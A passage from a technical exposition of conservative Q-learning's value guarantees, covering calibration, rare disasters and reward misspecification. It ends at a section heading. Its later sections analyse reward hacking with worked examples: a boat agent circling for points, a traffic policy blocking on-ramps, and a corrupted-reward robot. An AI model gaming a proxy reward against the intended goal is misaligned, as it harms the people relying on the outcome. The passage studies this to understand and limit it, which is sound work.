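Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for a version of CQL that uses function approximation. Their theorem rests on the assumptions described in the previous section: realisability (the best policy's Q-function is available), Bellman completeness (so are the necessary Bellman targets) and admissible data. Runs last H steps, and each reward is between 0 and 1. The learner picks the function f that minimises

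$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[f(s)-f(s,a)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}f(s,a))^2\big]$$

where f(s) is a smoothed maximum over actions and T̂f is the fitted Bellman target. With n recorded transitions, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{H^4}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{\lambda H^2 L}{n} + \frac{H\,C^{\pi^*}}{\lambda}\right)\right)$$

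Here π* is the best policy, C^{π*} measures how well the data cover it, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of available functions.

Liu and colleagues define J as the expected reward minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from a given reference policy. Dividing the loss by 2λ shows that CQL's penalty weight corresponds to 1/(2λ), not to the α in this formula.

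A large λ makes the penalty weak and leaves more room for sampling error, while a small λ makes the learner too pessimistic. The best choice of λ is proportional to √n. The bound is then proportional to √(C^{π*}/n), so four times as much data halves it. The corresponding CQL penalty weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the penalty does in the count-based methods. A designer usually doesn't know C^{π*}. If λ is chosen without it, the bound still shrinks at the 1/√n rate but grows in proportion to C^{π*} rather than its square root.

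The theorem is more useful for its rate than for estimating how much data a real task needs. With H = 10, α = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound drops below 10, the largest possible total reward, only after more than 10^13 transitions. Raising α lowers the bound, but it also makes J a poorer measure of ordinary return. For example, if the reference policy chooses evenly between two actions, a policy that always takes one of them loses about 0.69α per step in J.

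One also cannot simply set α to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that realisability, Bellman completeness and good coverage of the best policy are not enough by themselves. In their construction, two opening actions have almost the same reward. One eventually leads to state A and the other to state B, through many intermediate states. The best action in both A and B earns 1. The data include this action in B, but in A they include only an action that earns 0. The two actions missing from the data in A earn 1 and −2.

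The best achievable value is therefore 1 in both states, but the learner knows how to achieve it only in B. The data consist of separate transitions, so the learner can't easily trace which opening action leads to B, and guessing loses about half a unit on average. If the opening rewards differ by 0.01 and there are enough intermediate states, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 samples to avoid that loss reliably, and that number grows without limit as the difference shrinks. A learner can thus estimate the best values accurately without finding a policy that achieves them. Two ways to exclude such cases are the deduction in J and a clear gap between the best and second-best actions.

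### Average return and rare disasters

All these guarantees concern expected return. Suppose a policy gains 12 in 99 percent of episodes and loses 100 in the other 1 percent. Its mean return is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88. An estimate of 10 is a valid and fairly tight lower bound, but it contains no information about the losses, because a policy that earns exactly 10.88 in every episode could have the same estimate.

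Unlike the problem of a failure that never appears in the log, this one can arise even when the log contains thousands of disasters in exactly the right proportion and the estimated average is perfect. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. The average may be a sensible guide if a loss of 100 is a repair bill, but if it stands for an injury, the people affected may reasonably want a limit on how often it happens, which a bound on the mean doesn't provide.

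The bound limits how often disasters occur if returns are also capped. If no episode can return more than 12, a mean of at least 10 implies that at most (12 − 10)/(12 + 100), or about 1.8 percent, of episodes lose 100 or more. Without a cap, even frequent disasters are compatible with a mean of 10, provided that the other episodes earn enough.

Kumar and colleagues call the property in Theorem 3.6 "safe policy improvement", but it also refers to mean return. Suppose a cautious action always earns 10, and a risky one has the returns just described. The behaviour policy takes the risky action 10 percent of the time, so a disaster occurs in 0.1 percent of its episodes. With exact averages and α = 0.1, the policy that maximises CQL's estimate takes the risky action 49.6 percent of the time. The mean return rises from 10.09 to 10.44, and CQL's estimate of 10.26 for the new policy is a valid lower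 bound. The new policy meets the theorem's standard for improvement without needing any slack, yet disasters are about five times as frequent.

The penalty discourages unfamiliar actions, some of which may be dangerous in ways the data don't show. But it depends on how often an action appears in the log, not on how much harm the action can do. If the logged operators routinely took a dangerous shortcut, a policy that takes it equally often receives no penalty for it.

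## How far below the true value do the estimates fall in practice?

If no reward is negative, an estimate of zero for every policy is a valid lower bound. A reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper used this example to argue that the lower-bound theorems were not enough, because none proved that the estimates were near the true values. Another reviewer complained that the paper did not discuss how far the estimates fall below the true values, or whether that distance is reasonable.

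Kumar and colleagues replied by adding the improvement theorem (Theorem 3.6), which compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy. The first reviewer agreed that this eased the concern about vacuous results, and raised the paper's score. An estimate of zero for every policy could not support such a theorem, because it would not distinguish between policies. But the theorem doesn't limit the gap between estimate and true value. If CQL lowered every policy's estimate by a further 1,000, the same policy would still have the highest estimate, and the theorem would still hold.

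### The gap with unlimited data

With a fixed α, the gap in the exact case does not shrink as data accumulate, because it depends only on α and the discounted mismatch terms. Take the one-state task from the worked example, where the two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5, the data contain both equally often, and the policy picks the first 90 percent of the time. Its mismatch term is 0.64. With γ = 0.99 and α = 5, the true value is 95 and the two-sided estimate is

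$$95 - 5\times 100\times 0.64 = -225$$

Unlimited data would leave the estimate at −225. The reviewer's constant zero would be closer to the truth.

The gap does vanish in the count-weighted variant that Kumar and colleagues describe, whose update is

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)-\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}{N(s,a)}$$

Since N(s, a) equals the number of visits to the state times π̂_β(a|s), this is the ordinary two-sided update with α divided by the number of visits. With α = 500, the effective weight is 5 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 10,000, so the gap in the example falls from 320 to 3.2. But α has to grow with the data for the penalty to shrink no faster than the sampling error. The gap stays at 320 if α grows in proportion to the number of visits, and falls to 32 if α grows with its square root.

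The gap of 320 is so large because the example fixes the policy in advance. A learner that maximises the estimate would reject that policy, because the behaviour policy has no mismatch and its estimate is higher, at 75. With α = 5, the policy with the highest estimate picks the first action 51.25 percent of the time. Its estimate is 75.3 and its true value is 75.6. The bound is very tight, but the policy is poor, since always picking the first action would earn 100.

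As in the proof of the improvement theorem, this comparison means that the highest two-sided estimate can't be lower than the behaviour policy's value in the data.

A similar floor exists when training computes μ from the Q-values. Whatever μ is, the two-sided penalty averages to zero over the recorded actions at each state, so their average Q-value is their average reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the policy's actions have an average Q-value at least as high as that of the recorded actions, its estimated value at each state is at least this sum. Applying this inequality at each later state in turn shows that, in a table, the estimate is at least the behaviour policy's value in the data, whatever α is. The one-sided penalty has no such floor, because it lowers the Q-values of the recorded actions too.

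### The original measurements

To check the bound with neural networks, Kumar and colleagues trained policies on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They averaged the predicted value over the states in the dataset and subtracted the policy's actual discounted return. A negative difference means the prediction was too low.

| Dataset | CQL, two-sided | CQL, one-sided | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
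|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | 3.71 million | 24,050 | 65.93 |
| Mixed | −10.93 | −22.87 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399.46 |
| Medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.32 |

The columns for 2 and 20 networks show ensembles, which train several Q-functions and use the lowest prediction, a standard precaution against overestimation. BEAR, from the 2019 paper by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, restricts the policy to actions resembling the recorded ones. Only CQL's predictions were too low in every case. The one-sided penalty produced gaps 2 to 21 times as large as the two-sided one did, and the theory also implies that its gaps should be larger.

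BEAR's 4.32 on the medium dataset is the closest prediction in the table. It is a better estimate than CQL's −7.48 if only the size of the error matters, but it is not a lower bound.

A small gap also does not indicate a good policy. Of CQL's three Hopper policies, the one trained on the medium-expert dataset has the largest gap, 43, and the best score, 111 on a scale where 100 is an expert's performance. The policies with gaps of 10.93 and 7.48 scored 48.6 and 58. Better policies have higher true values, so a gap of 43 may be a smaller share of the true value than it seems. The table gives only differences, so that share cannot be calculated from it.

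Kumar and colleagues present these results as a check on Theorem 3.2, which covers every recorded state, and on its extension to linear features, which covers an average over states. The measurements test only the claim about the average. A mean difference of about −7.48 would also arise if the predictions were 20 too low in 90 percent of states and 105 too high in the rest. The prediction is an average over recorded states. If the actual return was instead averaged over starting states, part of the difference could come from that mismatch.

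Three datasets from one robot also can't establish that the bound holds elsewhere, as the Q-values above a million on human demonstrations showed. But the Hopper results do show that CQL's penalty can prevent the enormous overestimates the ensembles produced on the same data, and can leave an error of tens of units rather than thousands.

### When training continues online

A uniform error in the estimates does not harm a learner that only compares policies offline, but it can once the learner starts to collect new experience, because the new rewards are at their true scale.

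*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a simulated robot arm that must pick up an object and place it correctly with a distractor object present. The robot receives camera images as input and a reward only for success. After offline training, the policy achieved about half of the maximum return, but CQL's average Q-value was far below the true value. When online training began, the policy's success rate dropped sharply and took many trials to recover. The recovery coincided with a rise in the Q-values to the true range.

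The delivery robot can illustrate this explanation. Suppose its policy takes the corridor, which has a true value of 10 but an estimate of −5. During an early online run, the robot tries the ramp and earns 2. After the network learns from this run, the ramp's estimate may be close to 2, which is higher than −5, so the policy would switch to the ramp. Further corridor runs would correct the corridor's low estimate, but until then the robot would take the worse route.

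To prevent this, Nakamoto and colleagues require the estimates to be calibrated with respect to a reference policy. This means that at every recorded state, the learned policy's estimated value is at or above the reference policy's true value:

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$$

Together with CQL's lower bound, this would put the estimate between the reference policy's value and the learned policy's value. A constant estimate of zero fails the test whenever the reference policy earns a positive return. In the example, if the reference policy always takes the ramp, the estimate must be at least 2, so a ramp run that earns 2 no longer looks like an improvement.

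Their method, Cal-QL, uses the behaviour policy as the reference. It estimates V^ref(s) from the rewards that followed each state in the recorded run. Nakamoto and colleagues then change one line of CQL, so that the penalty becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

When a Q-value is below the reference value V^ref(s), the maximum equals V^ref(s), which does not depend on Q, so lowering the Q-value further no longer reduces the loss. The second term still raises the Q-values of recorded actions.

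Cal-QL was tested on 11 tasks, including maze navigation, kitchen tasks and object manipulation. The scores below are averages out of 100. Regret measures how much performance a method lost during online training, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst case. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is another offline method, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions.

| Method | Before online training | After online training | Regret |
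|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Calibration made little difference to the offline policies, which scored 42 and 44 on average. Its benefit came during online fine-tuning. On a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Calibration gave no such advantage on one of the medium-sized mazes, where CQL rose from 62 to 98 and Cal-QL reached 97.

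Nakamoto and colleagues also bound Cal-QL's total regret over K rounds. One form of the bound includes a term equal to K times the difference between the best policy's value and the reference policy's, so calibrating against a skilled behaviour policy gives a stronger bound than calibrating against a random one.

They describe Cal-QL's estimates as still at or below the learned policy's true value, but the new penalty does not guarantee this even in a table. Suppose two actions end the run with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the data contain them equally often, and a fixed policy picks the first 90 percent of the time. The behaviour policy's value is 0.75. With α = 5, minimising the two losses gives:

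| | True value | CQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Second action | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average under the policy | 0.95 | −2.25 | 1.125 |

CQL's average stays low because the large reduction for the first action outweighs the increase for the second. Cal-QL stops the reduction at 0.75 but leaves the increase in place. Its estimate is calibrated and much closer to the true value, but too high. In this example, the lower bound fails once α exceeds about 2.8.

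### Estimates below the behaviour policy's value

When values are stored in a table, a learner that favours highly rated actions would not need Cal-QL's correction, because the two-sided penalty already keeps its estimate at or above the behaviour policy's value in the data. Nakamoto and colleagues found that trained networks' estimates could fall below that value, especially when the data were narrow.

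The Cal-QL paper compared two datasets from a task in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, one with varied behaviour and one from a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. It measured how often Cal-QL's correction took effect, which happens when the reference value exceeds the learned Q-value. The correction almost never took effect with the varied data, and CQL and Cal-QL behaved alike. It took effect much more often with the narrow data, where CQL's Q-values were much lower. CQL's performance on that dataset dropped when online training began and did not recover.

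Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the low values to function approximation, and the three-state example from the discussion of linear features shows how this can happen. State A has two actions, with rewards of 5 and 3, that appear equally often in the data, so the behaviour policy's value there is 4. With a tabular Q-function, the average Q-value of the recorded actions would also be 4. But with the shared features and α = 4.5, the two Q-values are 3.5 and 2.5. The learned policy picks the action with the higher Q-value, so its estimated value is 3.5, which is below the behaviour policy's 4.

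A policy that has not finished training could also fall below the floor, even in a table, because it may still pick actions with lower Q-values than the recorded ones. Either way, the formula for the exact gap poorly predicts the size of a trained network's error. Nakamoto and colleagues report that conservative estimates can be far below the return of any possible policy. If rewards are 0 or 1 and some policy always fails, the lowest possible return is 0, so such an estimate is negative and the reviewer's zero would again be more accurate.

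### Tighter estimates since 2025

Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace CQL's penalty with a different update. Their policy picks a single action π(s) in each state, and actions are numbers, such as motor torques. The update simplifies to

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = (1-\upsilon\gamma)\,y(s,a) + \upsilon\gamma\,\hat Q^k(s,\pi(s)) - \gamma\omega\,(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

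The designer chooses υ between 0 and 1 and ω of at least 0. The middle term pulls each Q-value towards the current estimate for the policy's own action. The last term lowers the value of recorded actions that differ from the policy's.

Chen and Chen prove that these updates converge, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ + υγ(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and υ = 1, that factor is 0.9999 instead of the usual 0.99, so convergence can be about a hundred times slower. They also report bounds on the gap between learned and true values, with and without sampling error, and find that stronger constraints widen the gap.

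A limit on the size of an error does not guarantee a lower bound. The last term of the update is zero for the policy's own action, so in a table with exact averages and data that include that action, the updates converge to the policy's true value. This leaves no margin for sampling error, and increasing ω won't add one. With continuous actions, the estimate again depends on how the network generalises. In Chen and Chen's experiments on simulated robots, the resulting algorithm outperformed the methods they compared it with.

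Kim and Oh's multi-step method of 2026 also reduces the gap, but its lower bound applies to the mixture with weight λ on the behaviour policy, not to the learned policy alone. In the one-state task with γ = 0.5, a policy that always picks the worse action has a true value of 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the mixture's estimate is 1.2, below its true value of 1.25. But the learned Q-value for the policy's own action is 1.05, which is too high. Ordinary CQL would give 0.9. Training would normally move away from such a poor policy, but someone who uses the method to evaluate a fixed policy could get an overestimate.

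The tightening is also less certain with finite data, because using several steps enlarges the sampling error that Kim and Oh's proof has to allow for. Their sufficient α is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma\lambda)(1-\lambda)}$$

At γ = 0.99, raising λ from 0 (single-step updates) to 0.5 makes the required α about four times as large. It also halves the average penalty per unit of α, so the total penalty about doubles. A designer who wants a tighter estimate has to use a smaller α than the proof requires.

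In practice, smaller values worked well. On datasets from a simulated walking robot, Kim and Oh found that their method's scores depended less on α than CQL's did. Their method averaged 83.5 across 15 datasets of simulated locomotion, compared with 67.3 for CQL, and 66.3 across six maze datasets, compared with 50.6. They acknowledge that the method may perform worse when the recorded behaviour is low-quality, because the updates then rely more on poor actions.

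Kim and Oh also continued training online, without the penalty. The average Q-value rose gradually instead of jumping, and the policy either avoided the initial drop in performance or recovered quickly. When they started from CQL instead, a larger offline α led to a deeper drop. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved more slowly. These results suggest that their method's offline values were closer to the right scale, but their main experiments compare scores and average Q-values rather than comparing predicted values with true ones, as the Hopper test did.

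## What does the bound say if the recorded reward is not the intended goal?

A tighter estimate is closer to the policy's value under the recorded reward. Whether it also bounds the value under the intended reward depends on the assumption Kumar and colleagues use to control sampling error. They assume that the average recorded reward at each state and action converges to r(s, a) as records accumulate.

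If r describes whatever process produced the recorded rewards, this condition is an ordinary statistical one. If r is the intended reward, it is much stronger, because it requires the designers' reward numbers to be right on average at every state and action. CQL cannot check whether they are. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) note in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the theory of offline reinforcement learning guarantees performance only when the reward in the data is the true one, but they also find that policies trained on wrong rewards can behave well.

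### How a reward error reaches the estimate

Write the recorded reward as the intended reward plus an error:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{int}}(s,a) + \Delta(s,a)$$

A positive Δ means that the log overstates how good the action is. The error adds up along the policy's path just as the reward does:

$$V^\pi(s) = V^\pi_{\text{int}}(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Delta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

CQL's lower bound, when its conditions hold, puts the estimate at or below the left side. It follows that

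$$\hat V^\pi(s) \;\le\; V^\pi_{\text{int}}(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Delta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

So the estimate is at most the intended value plus the expected discounted sum of the reward errors that the policy meets.

For example, the delivery robot's coin-toss policy had a recorded value of 6 and a two-sided estimate of 4.22. Suppose the designers would count the harm of blocking the corridor as 12. The corridor's intended reward is then −2 instead of 10, while the ramp's stays at 2, so the policy's intended value is 0. The estimate of 4.22 is still a correct lower bound on the recorded value, but it overestimates the intended value.

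CQL's penalty can offset an error in the recorded reward, but only by luck, because the size of the mismatch term is unrelated to where the reward is wrong. With exact averages, the two-sided estimate equals the intended value plus the summed reward errors minus α times the summed mismatch terms. It therefore stays below the intended value whenever the summed penalties are larger than the summed errors. For a policy that copies the data, the mismatch terms are zero, so the whole error remains in the estimate.

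The direction of the error matters too. If no recorded reward is higher than the intended one, the estimate is still a lower bound on the intended value, but the learned policy can be terrible. For example, suppose that a useful action should earn 10 and a useless one 0, but the log records −5 and 0. The learner then prefers the useless action. If a programming error instead doubles every reward, the recorded reward still ranks all policies correctly, but a policy with an intended value of 5 can receive an estimate of 9.

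### Noise, known bias and unknown error

Random errors in the recorded reward average out. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 3 to a random half of the robot's rewards and subtracts 3 from the rest. After 100 records of an action, the average is typically off by about 0.3, and after 10,000 by about 0.03. The theorems already cover this sampling error with a larger C_r. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents pessimism as a remedy for this kind of error.

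The errors in the recorded reward have to average to zero at each state and action separately. If the errors are +4 on one action and −4 on another, they average to zero over a log with equal numbers of both, but they make the first action look 8 better relative to the second than it should, however many records there are.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also distinguishes noisy rewards, which most reinforcement learning methods tolerate, from rewards that can be systematically wrong. Rewards from a trained model are a common example of the second kind. If a designer fills in a log with the output of a fixed reward model, every record of the same state and action carries the same error. The recorded rewards for that state and action then don't vary, so a statistical test on them would not detect the error.

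The bound can be corrected if the reward error has a known upper limit. If Δ, the recorded reward minus the intended reward, never exceeds ε, its discounted sum is at most ε/(1 − γ). Subtracting that amount from the estimate gives a lower bound on the intended value. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the correction is 10. In a task that never ends, the correction is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest estimate.

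The error limit ε is hard to know. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a small limit but rejected the idea, because all their motivating examples violate it. A state can have a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, such an error forces ε = 1. At γ = 0.99 the correction is then 100, the full range of possible values, so the corrected bound gives no information.

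A limit on how many states have wrong rewards can be more useful than a limit on the size of each error. Everitt and colleagues suggest assuming that the recorded reward is certainly correct in some states and wrong in at most q of the others. Suppose q = 1 and γ = 0.99, and a policy always stays in one doubtful state with a recorded reward of 1. Its recorded value is 100, but its intended value could be 0. A policy that divides its discounted time equally among ten such states can lose at most a tenth of its value, so its intended value is at least 90. The designer has to justify q from knowledge of the task, since the log doesn't show which rewards are wrong.

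### Two designers with the same log

If nothing limits how far the recorded reward r can differ from the intended reward r_int, no calculation on the data can produce a useful bound on the intended value. For example, two designers could give CQL identical logs, where one wants exactly what r measures and the other wants the opposite, r_int = −r, but made a sign error in the reward code. CQL would return the same policy and the same value estimate for both.

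If that policy has a recorded value of 50, its intended value is 50 for the first designer and −50 for the second. An estimate is a lower bound for both only if it is −50 or less, and CQL's estimate is usually higher. With exact averages, its highest two-sided estimate is at least the behaviour policy's recorded value. If that value is positive, so is the estimate, but the second designer's intended value is negative.

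Other designers could have different goals. To be a lower bound for all of them, the estimate would have to equal the lowest value that any policy could have under any reward function, which wouldn't help in choosing a policy. More data doesn't change this, because a million more records would also be identical for both designers. Training a better network, or raising α until the bound on the recorded value is certain, doesn't make the two cases easier to tell apart.

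Everitt and colleagues prove a more general version. They let true rewards range from 0 to 1 and allow any relation between true and observed reward. For each possible true reward function, one minus that function is also possible, because a different pattern of corruption would turn it into the same observations. Over t steps, a policy's total true rewards under the two functions add up to t, so a policy that earns 80 over 100 steps under one function earns 20 under the other.

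"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures performance by regret, the shortfall from a policy that knows the true reward. Its theorem implies that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret of any policy. The result also covers learners that collect new experience, because the new rewards come from the same unreliable source. Trying an action missing from the log would correct CQL's guess about it, but would not correct a reward that is wrong every time.

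Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may be short-circuiting its sensor, but based on the rewards alone, it is equally possible that the shower reward is right and the reward for baking cakes is wrong. The robot needs another kind of information to distinguish these cases. Everitt and colleagues find that richer data, such as observations of what a human supervisor does, can sometimes resolve systematic sensor errors completely.

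### A boat that circles for points

Everitt and colleagues also cite a 2016 case in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race.

A one-step version shows what CQL does with such a reward. The boat either circles or finishes the race. The log records 10 for circling, which the designers value at 0, and 6 for finishing, which they value at 10. Half of the logged runs circle and half finish. For a policy that circles with probability p, the two-sided estimate is

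$$\hat V(p) = 6 + 4p - 4\alpha\,(p-0.5)^2$$

The intended value is 10(1 − p). Choosing the p with the highest estimate gives:

| α | Probability of circling | Recorded value | CQL's estimate | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 9 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Behaviour policy | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Every estimate is a correct and fairly tight lower bound on the recorded value. With α = 1, the estimate is 9 and the intended value is 0. A larger α raises the policy's intended value by keeping it closer to the data, but for every finite α that value is still below the behaviour policy's. The improvement theorem also holds in each row, since the recorded value rises above 8, even though the intended value falls.

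Raising α does not bring the highest estimate below the intended value either. For α of at least 1, that estimate is 8 + 1/α, which is always above 8, while the intended value is always below 5.

Optimisation increases the average reward error. The recorded reward is 10 too high for circling and 4 too low for finishing, so the average error over the data is 3. Under the policy that always circles, the average error is 10. Measuring the average error in the log would miss most of the problem, because training selects for actions with high recorded rewards, and some of those rewards are high by mistake.

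The one-sided penalty subtracts a further α from every policy's estimate. At α = 5, the boat circles 60 percent of the time, the one-sided estimate is 3.2, and the intended value is 4. The estimate is a lower bound on the intended value only because the extra deduction is larger than the error. If the designers valued circling at −10 because it endangers swimmers, the same policy's intended value would be −2 and the bound would fail. In both cases the policy has a lower intended value than the one that produced the data.

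### Rewards that disagree about some pair of policies

An incomplete recorded reward is harmless if raising the recorded value never lowers the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the recorded reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the recorded and intended rewards never conflict, because a plan that raises the recorded reward gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so the intended reward doesn't fall. If the recorded reward counts only the attic, the two can conflict, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms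 scores 0, although the other two rooms are worth 2 under the intended reward.

The case is no longer harmless once the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans each of the other rooms half the time, which gives it a recorded value of 1 and an intended value of 2. Another always cleans the attic, cleans the bedroom a tenth of the time and never cleans the kitchen, so its recorded and intended values are both 1.1. The second policy therefore ranks higher under the recorded reward, even though the first is better under the intended reward.

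Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them makes all policies equally good.

The proof is simplest if a policy can choose at random between other policies at the start of a run. If two rewards never conflict, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Any third policy can be compared with a lottery that runs the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise. If the third policy is worth as much as a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the best policy under the first reward, but only a 60 percent chance under the second, then a lottery with a 65 percent chance is worse than the third policy under the first reward and better under the second, which is a conflict. The two percentages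 must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without such a lottery, and to the set of policies that are nearly optimal under a given reward.

CQL's guarantee of improvement over the behaviour policy therefore does not extend to the intended reward merely because the recorded reward is a simplified version of it. The exception for limited sets of policies helps little here, because Kumar and colleagues built their version of CQL for simulated robots on soft actor-critic, which learns stochastic policies.

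The theorem proves that a conflicting pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts harmless conflicts, such as those involving a policy with a low recorded value and a very high intended one, which the learner would be unlikely to find.

### Rewards that correlate with the goal

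*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the recorded and intended rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. In one example, a traffic simulator, the recorded reward is average speed and the goal is short journeys. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but a program that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps. This let the cars already on the motorway drive faster and left the others waiting indefinitely.

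With such a correlation, they prove a lower bound on the intended value. Let J be the average discounted reward per step, σ and σ_int the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state-action pair. For any policy that keeps to pairs that the base policy visits,

$$\frac{J_{\text{int}}(\pi)-J_{\text{int}}(\pi_\beta)}{\sigma_{\text{int}}} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_\beta)}{\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

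The bound rises with the policy's improvement in recorded reward and falls with its distance from the base policy. Distance matters more when the recorded reward is less correlated with the intended goal.

In the boat example above, the correlation is −1, so the theorem does not apply. A more varied log can change that. Suppose the boat can also drift, which earns 0 under both rewards, and the log contains 45 percent drifting, 45 percent finishing and 10 percent circling. The correlation between recorded and intended rewards is then 0.59, and the behaviour policy has a recorded value of 3.7 and an intended value of 4.5. The last column gives the intended value that the theorem guarantees.

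| α | Probability of circling | CQL's estimate | Intended value | Guaranteed intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 8.2 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 6.97 | 4.91 | 4.89 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 6.24 | 6.55 | 5.98 |
| 1.85 | 0.27 | 5.39 | 7.30 | 6.05 |

In a one-step task with a single state, χ² equals CQL's mismatch term, so CQL's penalty provides some of what the theorem requires. The policy only circles when α = 0.2, but at α = 1.85 it mostly finishes races, and its intended value is well above the behaviour policy's. Raising α further moves the policy back towards the data, and its intended value falls towards 4.5.

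CQL's estimate is above the intended value in the first two rows and below it in the last two. A user can't tell from the estimate which case applies. The guaranteed values are reliable, but calculating them requires ρ and σ_int, and both depend on the intended reward, which the log does not contain.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that their condition also suits learned rewards. If a reward model predicts human ratings well on the kind of behaviour it was trained on, its output correlates with the true reward on that behaviour. The correlation can still break down when a policy moves to unfamiliar behaviour. Skalse and colleagues, by contrast, expect learned rewards to be hackable almost always, and recommend testing a policy trained on one before deploying it.

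### Why a penalty on actions is not enough in longer tasks

In tasks with many steps, CQL's penalty no longer matches the one in the theorem. CQL compares the probabilities of actions in each state, whereas the theorem compares how often the policies visit each state and action. A small change in action probabilities can greatly change how often the policy visits each state.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average divergence between action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in intended reward. Their theorem holds for every penalty that increases with this average, for a large family of divergences that includes CQL's.

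Their construction can be applied to the boat example. Let γ = 0.99. About a quarter of the runs start on the track, from which the boat can turn into the lagoon and never leave. At each step on the track, the logged boats have a 1 percent chance of turning into the lagoon. The intended reward per step is +1 on the track and −1 in the lagoon, and the recorded reward is −1 on the track and +1 in the lagoon. Nearly all the other runs stay in places where the two rewards agree, and half of these runs receive +1 per step while the other half receive −1. Over the whole log, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.5, and the behaviour policy's value is 0 under both.

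If the probability of turning rises from 1 to 2 percent, the recorded value rises from 0 to 8.3 and the intended value falls from 0 to −8.3. The action probabilities barely change, so CQL's penalty with α = 5 is only 0.42. CQL therefore estimates a value of about 7.9 for a policy whose intended value is −8.3. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty on visits, which would be 14.5 for the same change. That is more than the gain in recorded value, so a learner using this penalty would reject the change.

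They tested both kinds of penalty in 2024 with learners that could gather new experience. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the recorded reward gave the most weight to the cost of insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, at the best penalty weight they tried for each kind. Higher values are better.

| Training | True reward |
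|---|---|
| Recorded reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Recorded reward, chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Recorded reward, chi-squared penalty on state-action visits | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. With the penalty on visits, the policy came close to one trained on the true reward. In the traffic simulator, both penalties improved on the base policy, and the difference between them was small.

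These experiments did not use CQL, and they applied penalties to the policy rather than to Q-values. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline methods might also prevent reward hacking. They regard offline learning and reward hacking as fundamentally different problems, because the difficulty in offline learning is missing data, while reward hacking in their setting comes from a wrong reward.

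### The lowest value over a set of candidate rewards

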